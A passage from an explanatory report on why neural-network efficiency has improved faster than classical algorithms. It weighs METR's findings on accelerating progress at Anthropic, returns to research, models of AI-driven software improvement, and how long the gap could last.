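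*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, suggests instead that Anthropic may have got the same one-time boost from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, but later. OpenAI's rate of progress on the public version of the index roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. AI agents were too weak then to have caused the change. Anthropic's rate of progress also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025.

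This would explain why the acceleration looks smaller when METR includes other developers, some of which had already sped up. METR itself thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, so the disagreement is mainly about what has kept progress fast since then. METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted, and the shape of the trend doesn't settle the question either. dprkay (2026) replotted the scores in *dprkay's Shortform* and found they fit a jump with Anthropic's Mythos models followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate.

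Either explanation affects the estimates of returns to research. Davidson argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that if AI did not add much labour, the existing research effort must have produced more progress than expected. He thinks some of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning making progress easier.

AI systems that improve their own software could keep speeding up with a fixed stock of chips only if the return is above 1, so that each round of improvement makes the next one faster. In Tadepalli's model, AI must also take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, but he warns against reading this as a probability. The model also leaves out the computation needed for experiments.

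AI systems did little of the research between 2012 and 2023, so they can't be the reason neural networks improved faster than classical algorithms in those years. AI systems could have a large effect on the gap from now on.

### How long the gap could last

For problems like sorting, where a proof rules out a better growth rate, the gap in rates of progress will last as long as neural networks keep improving. If deep learning's youth explains its speed, the gap should narrow as the field ages, as it did for linear programming software after 2004.

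Growth in human effort can't sustain the gap for long. A company of 5,000 people that grew 2.4-fold a year would employ more than 30 million after ten years. If growth in AI research effort slowed to the 7% a year typical of chips, efficiency would improve by only about 7% a year with a return of 1.07, and by about 34% with a return of 4.4. The lower rate is below the long-run rate for the median family of classical algorithms on problems with a million items.

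The advantage that neural networks get from hardware should last as long as chip makers keep designing for them. It could shrink if developers adapt solvers and other classical programs to the same chips, as they have with some linear programming solvers. Slower growth in computing power would probably slow progress in neural networks more than in classical algorithms, because neural network researchers depend more on experiments.

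AI research could widen or narrow the gap. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, which suggests faster progress in neural networks. But AI models have found better formulas for classical problems that had seen no improvement for decades, and a proof checker can confirm such results without an expensive training run. Progress on classical algorithms could therefore speed up too, at least where they have not reached the theoretical minimum.
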